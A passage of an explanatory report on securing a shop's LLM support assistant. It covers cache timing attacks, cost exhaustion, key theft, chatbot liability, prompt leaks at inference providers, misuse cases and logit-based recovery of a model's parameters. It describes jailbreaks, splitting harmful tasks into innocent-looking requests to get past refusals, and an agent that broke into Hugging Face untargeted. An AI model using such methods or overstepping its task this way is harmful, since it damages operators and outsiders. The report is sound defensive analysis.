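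Suppliers use a different kind of cache. When many requests begin with the same text, the supplier can process that text once and reuse the result, so later matching requests get faster replies. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of hosted models, lists some in which attackers used this timing to infer other users' prompts. The attacker sends a guess at how someone's prompt begins and keeps it if the reply comes quickly. In an ideal case, where the cache matched one digit at a time, an attacker could find a six-digit order number in at most 60 guesses instead of a million. Real caches usually match longer stretches of text, and network delays blur the timing, so the attack is harder in practice.

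A supplier can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each account. But all the shop's customers reach the supplier through the shop's one account, so they would still share a cache. The shop can fix this by inserting a random string, different for each customer, before any private text. Customers can still share the cached system prompt that comes before the string, but one customer's guess at another's data never matches the cache.

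Memory is the simplest case. Notes from a customer's earlier sessions should be stored under her account, and the client should load them only after she logs in. A memory shared by all customers is a bad idea even if it contains no private data, because any user could try to get a false returns policy saved there for everyone else.

### Running up the bill

Operators usually pay for each token, and a user can make the assistant consume many tokens with one short message. Invicti reports that OWASP rewrote its entry on unbounded consumption to focus on this imbalance, because one input can cost many times more when a model reasons at length, reads images or calls a chain of tools. Limiting the number of requests is therefore no longer enough to control spending.

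An agent's costs grow faster than its number of steps, because the client sends the whole sequence back to the model each time. If the sequence starts with *s* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* calls process this many tokens in total:

*ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

Suppose a user asks the shop's assistant to compare every kettle on several websites. The sequence starts at 11,000 tokens, each page adds 2,000, and the agent makes 40 calls. The calls average 50,000 tokens, so the request uses 2 million, which costs 10 dollars at a hypothetical price of 5 dollars per million. A user who is allowed 1,000 requests could spend 10,000 dollars of the shop's money without breaking any rule.

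Limiting the agent to 20 calls would reduce the cost of this request to 3 dollars, less than a third, because the later calls are the longest. A token limit gives a firmer guarantee. If the shop allows each user 200,000 tokens a day, no user can cost more than 1 dollar a day:

200,000 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 dollar

The comparison of kettles would then stop after ten calls. An ordinary order question that takes three calls uses 39,000 tokens, so an honest customer could ask five a day. That is enough for most people but might annoy someone with a complicated return. The shop should check its logs before it sets the limit.

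The client must check the limit before every call and reserve enough tokens for the longest reply it permits. If it checked only at the start of a request, a single request could use all 2 million tokens. Requests that run at the same time must share one allowance. The shop should also count the tokens that the model generates while reasoning, which the customer never sees. Most suppliers charge more for generated tokens than for input tokens, so setting the limit in dollars avoids having to treat the two separately.

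A limit per user doesn't cap the total if users can open new accounts freely. With 10,000 fake accounts, an attacker could again cost the shop 10,000 dollars a day, so the shop also needs a daily cap on total spending. But an attacker who uses up that budget can shut the assistant down for everyone. The shop can reserve part of the budget for customers who have placed an order, and give anonymous visitors a much smaller allowance.

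OWASP also recommends circuit breakers for agents, which are checks in code that stop a run when it behaves abnormally, for example by repeating the same tool call. These also help with accidents, because an agent can get stuck in a loop without any attacker. Operators have little research to guide them here. Only 13.3% of the studies that Zhou and colleagues collected dealt with any of three topics: cost and availability, whether customers get the model they pay for, and accountability.

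### Stolen access keys

The supplier recognises the shop by an access key, a long string that the client sends with each request. Anyone who steals the key can send requests straight to the supplier at the shop's expense. The limits in the shop's code do not apply, because these requests never pass through it.

Thieves look for these keys automatically. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment with decoy servers that offered fake credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Over six days, six machines, apparently run by one operator, took 53 of the fake credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried to use the credentials on the cheapest text-generating model in Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. The thief's script also looked for files in which developers commonly keep keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. It posed as dozens of well-known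 web crawlers, including those of AI companies, so that its requests would look like ordinary visits from different sources. A server that limits requests separately for each named crawler would have missed the pattern.

The decoys show how little time an operator has, though not how often thieves find real keys. A monthly bill, or even a daily report, will alert a shop to a theft far too late. The supplier's spending cap is the most useful protection because it still works when the thief bypasses the shop's software.

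Some keys are easy to find because their owners published them by mistake. Kobie reports in *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* that the security company Wiz found AI companies' keys and tokens on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Half of Wiz's warnings to the companies got no answer or never arrived. A shop can at least make sure that someone reads the messages sent to its address for security reports.

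An attacker can also steal keys from the software that handles them. LiteLLM is a popular gateway between applications and their model suppliers, so it has access to the keys for all those suppliers. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, which remained available for about three hours. SQLServerCentral puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, or more than 400,000 every three hours, although many of the downloads during the attack would have been of older versions. Pinning each package to an exact version would have protected the shop, which should do this anyway.

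The shop should give each part of its product a separate key with its own cap, so that it can cancel one key without stopping the other parts. It should keep the keys on the server. Anyone who inspects the code of a web page or phone app can read a key stored there, and anyone who extracts a hidden prompt can read a key inside it.

### Promises the assistant has no authority to make

A customer may also cost the shop money by relying on what the assistant says. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after the journey.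 Moffatt flew at full price, applied, and got no refund.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its information was accurate, and the passenger, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on it. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

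The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may well not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. However, the decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't establish that a chatbot can make a contract for its owner. Moffatt won because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot's answer, and a hostile user would find that much harder to show. In December 2023, for example, a user got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar. Few judges would think the user expected to receive the car, and the dealer did not deliver it.

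A later American decision, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), favored the company. A court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false accusation of embezzlement. The court considered OpenAI's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the answer didn't believe it. A similar warning probably wouldn't protect the shop, because the case concerned damage to a reputation, and a shop that directs customers to its assistant for questions about returns would struggle to argue that they should have ignored the answers.

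The model can write the conversation, but prices, return periods and discounts should come from the shop's records. The client can display these terms in a separate box that the model cannot edit. Any offer outside those terms should need an employee's approval. The shop should also keep the transcripts so that it can check whether a customer asked an honest question or spent a long time persuading the assistant to offer a discount.

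### Secrets that leak from the supplier's side

Even if every user behaves well, the shop's prompts can leak after they leave its servers. Some operators call models through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. The operator may never have heard of the provider that receives its customers' messages.

Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) describes a large test of what happens to such prompts. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million of them to widely used AI services, each with its own fake secrets. These included web addresses and working access keys for empty Amazon accounts that recorded every login. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that each secret existed in only one place, so any use of it meant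 that somebody had read the prompt. Dragos could then tell which model, route and privacy setting the prompt had used.

Dragos also traced the companies that relayed its requests. Each prompt contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each gateway included the error message from the gateway behind it in its own, so the final message showed the chain of gateways. Of about two thousand routes that Dragos traced this way, several hundred included a system it could not identify.

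Most seriously, attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They tested some keys within hours, then tried to switch on hosted models and create new users. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services. The same providers were handling real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

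Privacy settings gave little protection. Many providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to routinely store a prompt after answering it. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests used this setting. In the largest breach, the attackers also had keys from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it came in, before a storage rule could take effect. No provider has confirmed this, but it fits the pattern well.

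Other leaks needed no break-in. On one marketplace, which sends requests to whoever offers the lowest price, sellers listed cheap models, turned on logging and read the requests they received. According to KBY Technologies, one person on a home connection in France entered passwords from two of the prompts by hand. Dragos also found that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. They had opened links from about two thirds of the prompts sent with a setting against data collection or retention.

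An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because an automatic scanner can open it without any person reading the prompt. The Chinese AI company MiniMax gave this explanation in its own case. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them and visited some of them, even when the requests asked for zero retention. MiniMax has since disabled this on the routes it has confirmed. But a scanner cannot easily explain another of Dragos's observations about the unnamed lab. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored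 copy.

The test can prove that a leak happened but not that a service is safe, since a thief who copies a prompt and never uses the secret leaves no trace. No one can calculate a leak rate from the two million prompts either, because Dragos chose the services and the attackers chose which secrets to try. Dragos has not named the three breached providers, so operators can't check their own contracts against the list. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn 125 model endpoints from its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution. It is not clear whether these are the same three providers. OpenRouter also said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

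By 22 November, four suppliers had confirmed leaks of their own, one of them before Dragos published its report, which makes the general picture more credible:

| Supplier | What happened | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of sample prompts | Requests to three models, mostly from four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections | Requests to one DeepSeek model between 21 October and 8 November |
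| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax that should have gone elsewhere | Prompts that MiniMax could have read or stored |
| NEAR AI | An attacker exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models | Possibly live requests on one server, and account details of about 100 users |

The details of the first three come from KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, adds that the stolen samples contained five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed live requests, including some in the company's confidential mode, which uses special hardware to keep prompts private. A breach at a supplier can harm an application's customers even if they don't know the supplier exists. In November, a breach at the provider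 Fireworks AI exposed some users' chats with Notion AI, the assistant in a note-taking product. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, describes it as the provider's second incident.

The shop has limited control over these risks. Zhou and colleagues found no cryptographic or hardware protection that a customer could use against a dishonest provider without that provider's help. Dragos recommends that customers choose the provider themselves rather than let the gateway select one, check that the privacy settings actually change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes the intermediaries, but a breach at that company would still expose the prompts. Running a model on the shop's own machines removes the supplier too, but the shop then has to secure those machines itself, and the installations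 that Intruder found were badly secured.

Sending the model less personal data is cheaper. The client can replace the customer's name and address with placeholders before it calls the model, then restore them in the reply. Customers will still type personal details into the chat, and software will catch only some of them. But a thief who copied the prompt about the broken kettle would usually learn what broke and when it arrived, not who owned it. The shop can also use Dragos's method and plant a few fake keys of its own in test prompts, which gives it some chance of learning about a leak before its customers do.

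## Preventing use of the product to harm outsiders

Users can use a product to harm outsiders in several ways. One is the fourth risk on the shop's list, writing fraudulent letters with the assistant's help.

### How users turn a product on third parties

Fraud takes a lot of ordinary writing, and a model can write fluent letters in a language the fraudster barely speaks or keep up a false identity through weeks of messages. It can also write malware, look for weaknesses in someone's website, explain a dangerous procedure in chemistry or biology, or help a harasser collect a person's private details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude in attacks on European political parties and media. The hacktivist's main tool was a search engine for exposing people's personal information.

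In most of these examples, the user takes text or code from the product and does the harm elsewhere. It is worse for the operator if the product itself carries out the harmful act. If the shop's assistant could email any address, a user might persuade it to send a false invoice. The invoice would come from the shop's mail server under the shop's name, so the recipient's spam filter would treat it as a genuine email from the shop. Zhang and colleagues include tools with too many privileges and automatic publishing without review among the routes to misuse.

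An operator's exposure therefore depends on what its product adds to what a user could get elsewhere:

| Product | What a hostile user gains | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Text, code and explanations on almost any subject | Refusals, filters and monitoring of accounts |
| Coding agent | Code that the agent has already run and corrected, and perhaps an internet connection | An isolated machine that can reach only listed destinations |
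| Support assistant | Some free writing, and the shop's name if it can send messages | Narrow tools and fixed wording |

The operator of a general assistant can't rule out many subjects, because honest users also ask about poisons, weapons and fraud. It is similarly hard to rule out actions for a coding agent, because testing your own website for security flaws takes the same commands as testing a stranger's, and the agent can't easily check who owns the site. If the agent attacks a stranger, the traffic may come from the operator's network. Such an attack might not need a hostile user, since an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets.

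Preventing harm to outsiders is much easier for the shop. A fraudster can get a letter from a free chatbot, so the shop's assistant offers little extra help unless it can also send the letter.

### Cases that suppliers caught

The newest supplier report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026, 16 November), describes what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains how the system worked. Several agents compared the code of widely used software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote a program to exploit it, and ran that program against sites that had not yet updated. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The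 system used both leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own machines.

Two months earlier, Google had described an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a credential theft campaign in less than six hours. According to ITPro, the campaign collected thousands of third parties' credentials.

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, agents searched for targets, broke in and copied data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. A suspected member of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage operation had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

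IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026) reports on a Cambodian scam network that OpenAI made public on 31 July. The network used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to victims and produce advertisements for false investments in cryptocurrency and gold. It also used the model to draft internal notices and translate staff conversations. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* also describes romance fraud and scammers posing as police. OpenAI does not know the total losses, although some of the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars.

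This fits a pattern OpenAI had already described in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which found criminals adding AI to their existing routines rather than inventing new ones. The same was true of a Russian propaganda operation in Latin America that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research centre. But according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know who was paying them.

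These reports are good evidence of what happened in the sessions that suppliers examined, because a supplier can read what the user asked and what the model did. They are poor evidence of how common misuse is, since Anthropic, for example, states that it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. A supplier also sees only its own part of an operation and may need outside help to find that part. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian network began with a tip from WhatsApp.

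Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common misuse was writing malware and other offensive tools, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Because the sample includes only accounts that were caught, this figure can't show what share of all users write malware.

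### The data breach in Spain

A regulator rather than a supplier disclosed the Spanish case. On 14 September 2026 Francisco Pérez Bes, president of Spain's data protection agency, announced the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to the agency's account, reported in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026), an agent based on a "known language model" scanned generic files and logged in to a system. It then searched the application for vulnerabilities without further direction and found some that let it change personal data and open invoices.

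The agency based this on a breach notification that it had not yet investigated in detail. But it described the agent as an instrument for linking the stages of the attack, which suggests that somebody used it on purpose. The agency did not name the model, the attacker or the organisation, or say how many people the breach affected.

Simon Phillips, of the security company CybaVerse, thought the case implied that an attacker had got round the safeguards of an advanced model. The published facts are also consistent with an attacker who used a model with few safeguards, or who divided the work into requests that looked harmless. Until the agency finishes its investigation, the case shows only that an organisation outside the AI industry has reported an intrusion of the kind that suppliers describe.

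### Do models make people more capable?

Case reports cannot rule out that a criminal who used a model would have succeeded without it. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but its investigators lack the comparison group that a controlled experiment would have.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. This is stronger evidence about capability than any number of anecdotes, because chance alone decided who got the help.

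The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because it could have missed a moderate benefit. If it had two equal groups and about half of the people in each completed a given task, a difference of up to about 16 percentage points would not be statistically significant. The result also applies only to novices. An experienced biologist might know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. The models are now more than a year old, so the trial can't show what current ones add.

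An AI agent can do more of the work in a cyberattack than in laboratory biology. A novice with good instructions still has to handle the cells and liquids, whereas an agent can carry out a digital attack itself and learn within seconds whether it worked. Anthropic describes a group in China's Hunan province whose agents wrote attack code, tested it on copies of the target product and revised it until it succeeded. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws not yet known to the software's maker) in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, though one of them had interned at a security company.

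Google's figures are consistent with this. It counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. In May, Google had reported the first zero-day exploit it believed had been developed with AI. But the monthly count includes flaws that people found without AI, and August may have been unusual. More attempts also may not mean more successful attacks. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws in the programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

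The evidence that LLMs give real help to people who misuse them is thus much stronger for cyberattacks, where they mainly increase speed and the number of targets, than for biological work by novices. In the misuse cases it reported, Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except in one attempt to copy a model. The attackers in the other cases used weaker models, so these cases probably understate what attackers could do with the strongest ones.

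### Narrowing the product

If the shop's assistant can't write letters, the shop doesn't have to decide whether a letter is fraudulent. The action-selector design, with its fixed menu, leaves a fraudster almost nothing to misuse. If the shop wants more natural conversation, it can keep replies short and let the email tool send only approved templates to the address on the customer's account. Those emails should not include the customer's own text, since a user could open an account with a victim's email address and put a threat in the message field.

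Some operators instead tell the model to discuss only the company's products. This discourages casual misuse but is as weak as any other rule in a prompt. A separate classifier that checks whether a message concerns an order is harder to manipulate, though it will make mistakes. A customer who writes that her kettle exploded and burned her hand should reach an employee quickly, but a crude filter might mistake her message for one about making bombs.

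Restricting an assistant to planned tasks, even when it works perfectly, also blocks harmless uses that nobody planned. A kettle shop's customers may want its assistant to translate a returns label or help them write to the courier, and losing these uses matters little. A general assistant would lose most of its value, and a coding agent that could not open network connections could not install software packages or test a website. The agent's operator can allow connections to a list of package servers and the user's own test site, and ask for proof of ownership before adding any other site.

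### Refusals and requests that look innocent

Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the operator gets this protection without extra work. In one of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian developer was building malware and fake login pages, and Claude refused nine out of ten of his or her openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small web-development tasks across several sessions.

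Claude similarly refused two other Iranian units when they openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it helped them with many requests to build surveillance software. A request for a form that collects names and passwords looks the same whether the developer owns the site or is imitating it. Better training on single requests can't fully solve this, because the evidence of harm is in the other requests or in what the user does afterwards.

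Jailbreaks are a different weakness, because the model complies even though the harmful purpose is visible. Users look for a framing that the training did not cover, or keep trying. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude refused at first but complied after further prompting. A refusal also has limited effect if another model will comply. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

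Training a model to refuse more readily would catch more of these requests, at the expense of people with good reasons to ask. A nurse needs to know what dose of a drug is dangerous. A security engineer needs working attack code to test a repair. (Some refusals protect a supplier's political interests rather than anybody's safety, and an assessor has to test for those separately.)

The natural way to detect a harmful task split across several requests is to review the whole account. Requests for a login page, a tool that forwards passwords and a script that hides a file from antivirus software are more suspicious together than separately. But the operator or supplier has to store conversations to connect these requests, and stored conversations can leak. A shop that deletes its chats after a day protects its customers' privacy but cannot detect a fraud that took a week.

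### Why most of a good filter's alarms are false

Many suppliers add classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise harmful text. An input classifier checks the request and can block it before it reaches the main model. An output classifier checks the reply, so it may catch a harmful answer to a request whose wording disguised its purpose. The reply must either be held back until the check is complete or risk being cut off after the user has begun reading. Google uses classifiers for Gemini, and Anthropic recently introduced new ones for weapons development and powerful explosives.

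As with the detector for hostile emails, most alarms will be false if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and the filter is a very good one. Out of 10 million requests it would produce:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
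| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Let through | 1 | about 9,989,900 |

The share of alarms that are correct is:

99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

The filter flags 99% of harmful requests, but it also flags roughly a hundred honest requests for each harmful one, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. Catching every harmful request would hardly raise that share. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the rate of false alarms about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 honest requests.

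If people spent two minutes reviewing each of the 10,099 alarms, the work would take about 337 hours, or 42 eight-hour days. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be a harmful request, so reviewers would tend to approve everything, like the employee who checks 200 refunds a day, and could easily miss a real case that looked unusual.

If the filter blocks requests automatically, nobody has to review anything, but about 10,000 honest requests, or one in a thousand, go unanswered. These mistakes will not fall evenly across users. If all of them fell on the 1% of requests that come from people such as nurses and security engineers, the filter would refuse 10% of their requests. An average over all users would hide this, so an assessor should measure wrongful refusals on a set of legitimate requests from the people most likely to trigger the filter.

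A second, slower classifier that examines only the flagged requests can reduce the number that people must review. Suppose it keeps 95% of the harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones. About 94 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain, so nearly half the alarms are correct, and a person could review them all in six and a half hours. However, the two filters together catch 94 harmful requests instead of 99. The calculation also assumes that the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first, but two classifiers trained on the same examples may both mistake the nurse's request for a poisoner's.

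The operator's response to an alarm should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Explaining the purpose of a request takes an honest user a minute, while closing an account may shut down a business's product. An honest user who makes 1,000 requests a year can expect one false alarm. If alarms were independent, a rule that banned accounts at the first alarm would ban 63% of such users within a year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A rule that waited for five alarms would ban about one in 270 and still catch a fraudster who sent 20 undisguised requests. The security engineer would reach five alarms quickly, though, so a person should review the account before closing it.

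With 3,000 messages a day and the same invented rates, the shop would get about three false alarms a day and about one harmful request a month. One employee could read the alarms in a few minutes. But the filter would add very little if the shop has already removed free writing and open email from its assistant. It might also refuse harmless questions from three customers a day, such as a question about a kettle.

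### Identity checks and account bans

Identity checks make it harder to open new accounts after a ban and give investigators a name. They also deter honest users, exclude people without the right documents, and require the operator to store or pay for sensitive data. Criminals may still pass them. Anthropic describes an attacker who sent victims to a lookalike verification page that relayed a real company's identity check. Once the victims completed the check, the attacker took over the verified session. Other attackers used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

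Checks on users are therefore best kept for the few functions that justify them. A shop has no reason to ask customers for identification before answering questions about its products. A supplier might, however, ask security professionals to prove their employment before giving them a model that refuses less. This would also help the people whose requests filters refuse most often.

A ban ends an attacker's access to one account and possibly to the accounts connected with it. OpenAI also blocked new registrations by the Cambodian network. But its 2025 report described a probably Russian propaganda operation that had returned after an earlier ban, and the Iranian malware developer used free accounts in 16 organisations.

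Some harm continues even when a ban on a user works perfectly. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped further design work, but the ban had no effect on the platform because it ran on local machines with local models. A supplier could have prevented much more by noticing the project in its first week than by noticing it after the software was finished.

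If one customer uses the assistant for fraud, the supplier could suspend the service for all the shop's customers, because it may see only the shop's account. The shop should record which customer made each request, so that it can suspend an abuser itself and show the supplier what it did. It should also publish an address where people who aren't customers can report abuse, and make sure somebody reads the reports. A stranger who receives a threatening letter in the shop's name may be the only person able to tell the shop about it.

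## Preventing recovery of a model's parameters through its interface

Writers use "model theft" for three ways a competitor might obtain a model. The competitor can break into the supplier's machines and copy the weight files, which store the model's parameters. As a customer, it can send queries and compute some of the parameters from the numbers returned. It can also collect answers and train another model to imitate them, which may reproduce the behaviour without revealing any parameters.

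Theft of the weight files, recovery of parameters through the interface, and imitation of the model each need different defences. Encryption and access controls protect the weight files, but not the information that the interface returns to every paying customer. Limits on the returned numbers can stop a customer from computing parameters, but they don't prevent imitation, which needs only the text of the answers. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a copy can agree with the original on a test set without having the same weights, so agreement alone does not prove that anyone has recovered parameters.

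### Why the scores reveal a model's width

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. The logits come from one multiplication:

z = Wh

Here *h* is the hidden state, a list of *d* numbers that represents the text so far, and *d* is the model's width. *W* is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns, and *z* contains one logit per token. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

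Every *z* is a sum of the *d* columns of *W*, weighted by the entries of *h*. All the logit vectors therefore lie in a space of *d* dimensions, even though each has 100,000 entries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed at about the same time how a customer can exploit this.

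The customer collects the logit vectors for more than *d* different prompts as the columns of a matrix *Q*. This matrix equals *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the unknown hidden states, so at most *d* columns of *Q* can be independent. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits *Q* into independent directions and gives each a size, called its singular value. Barring unlikely coincidences, *d* of the singular values are non-zero. Rounding errors make the rest tiny rather than zero, so the customer looks for a sharp drop in the values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

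### A case with four tokens

Suppose an invented model has four tokens and a width of 2. Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5):

| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the logits and checks whether the third column is a mixture of the first two. For tokens A and B, *a* + 3*b* = 5 and 2*a* + *b* = 5, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The same mixture gives 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 for C and 2 × 0 + 5 = 5 for D. Both match the observed logits, so the third prompt adds no new direction. The singular values are about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Two of them are non-zero, which shows that the width is 2.

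The first two columns also give the attacker a version of *W*, with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). The numbers differ from the secret ones, but the relations between tokens are the same. In both tables, C's row is the sum of A's and B's, and D's row is twice A's minus B's.

The attacker's table is *WG*, where *G* is an unknown invertible 2-by-2 matrix, in this case made of the first two hidden states. The logits alone do not reveal *G*, because a model with the table *WG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*h* would produce the same logits, (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*. For a real model, the singular value decomposition uses all the prompts at once, which reduces the effect of rounding errors but still leaves an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix.

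### Getting the scores that an interface hides

Commercial interfaces have usually returned log-probabilities for a few top tokens, not all the logits. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every candidate token at a given position, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

To see the other tokens, the attacker needs a control called logit bias, which lets a customer add a chosen number to a token's logit. Adding a large bias *B* to token *i* pushes it into the top five beside the model's usual favourite, *R*. If their log-probabilities in the reply are *yᵢ* and *yᵣ*, then:

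zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

When each reply includes five scores, one query reveals the scores of four new tokens relative to *R*, so recovering the full vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of the company's models in January 2024. They recovered the whole final layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to the unknown matrix, and OpenAI confirmed their widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, but did not extract the layers, to protect the weights. They estimated that extraction would cost under $2,000 for one version and about $8,000 for the other.

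OpenAI asked them not to publish those widths. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have raised the estimate. The guess is reasonable, but the measurement alone supports only an upper limit on the width.

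OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A copy of the research code's notes on Ecosyste.ms dates OpenAI's change to 3 March 2024. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by September 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial supplier that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only on a few models through workarounds. The available settings differ between models, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion*, so an assessor should check the exact model in use.

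### What top scores still reveal

Hiding all but the top scores makes each reply much less informative. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much remains unknown when an interface returns the top 20 scores. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model they had fine-tuned on mathematics. If the interface returned true log-probabilities, the hidden tokens had 17.6% of the probability on average, and an attacker would know the total but not how it was divided among them. If it returned only relative scores, the attacker would know only that the hidden share was between zero and an upper limit that averaged 90.8%.

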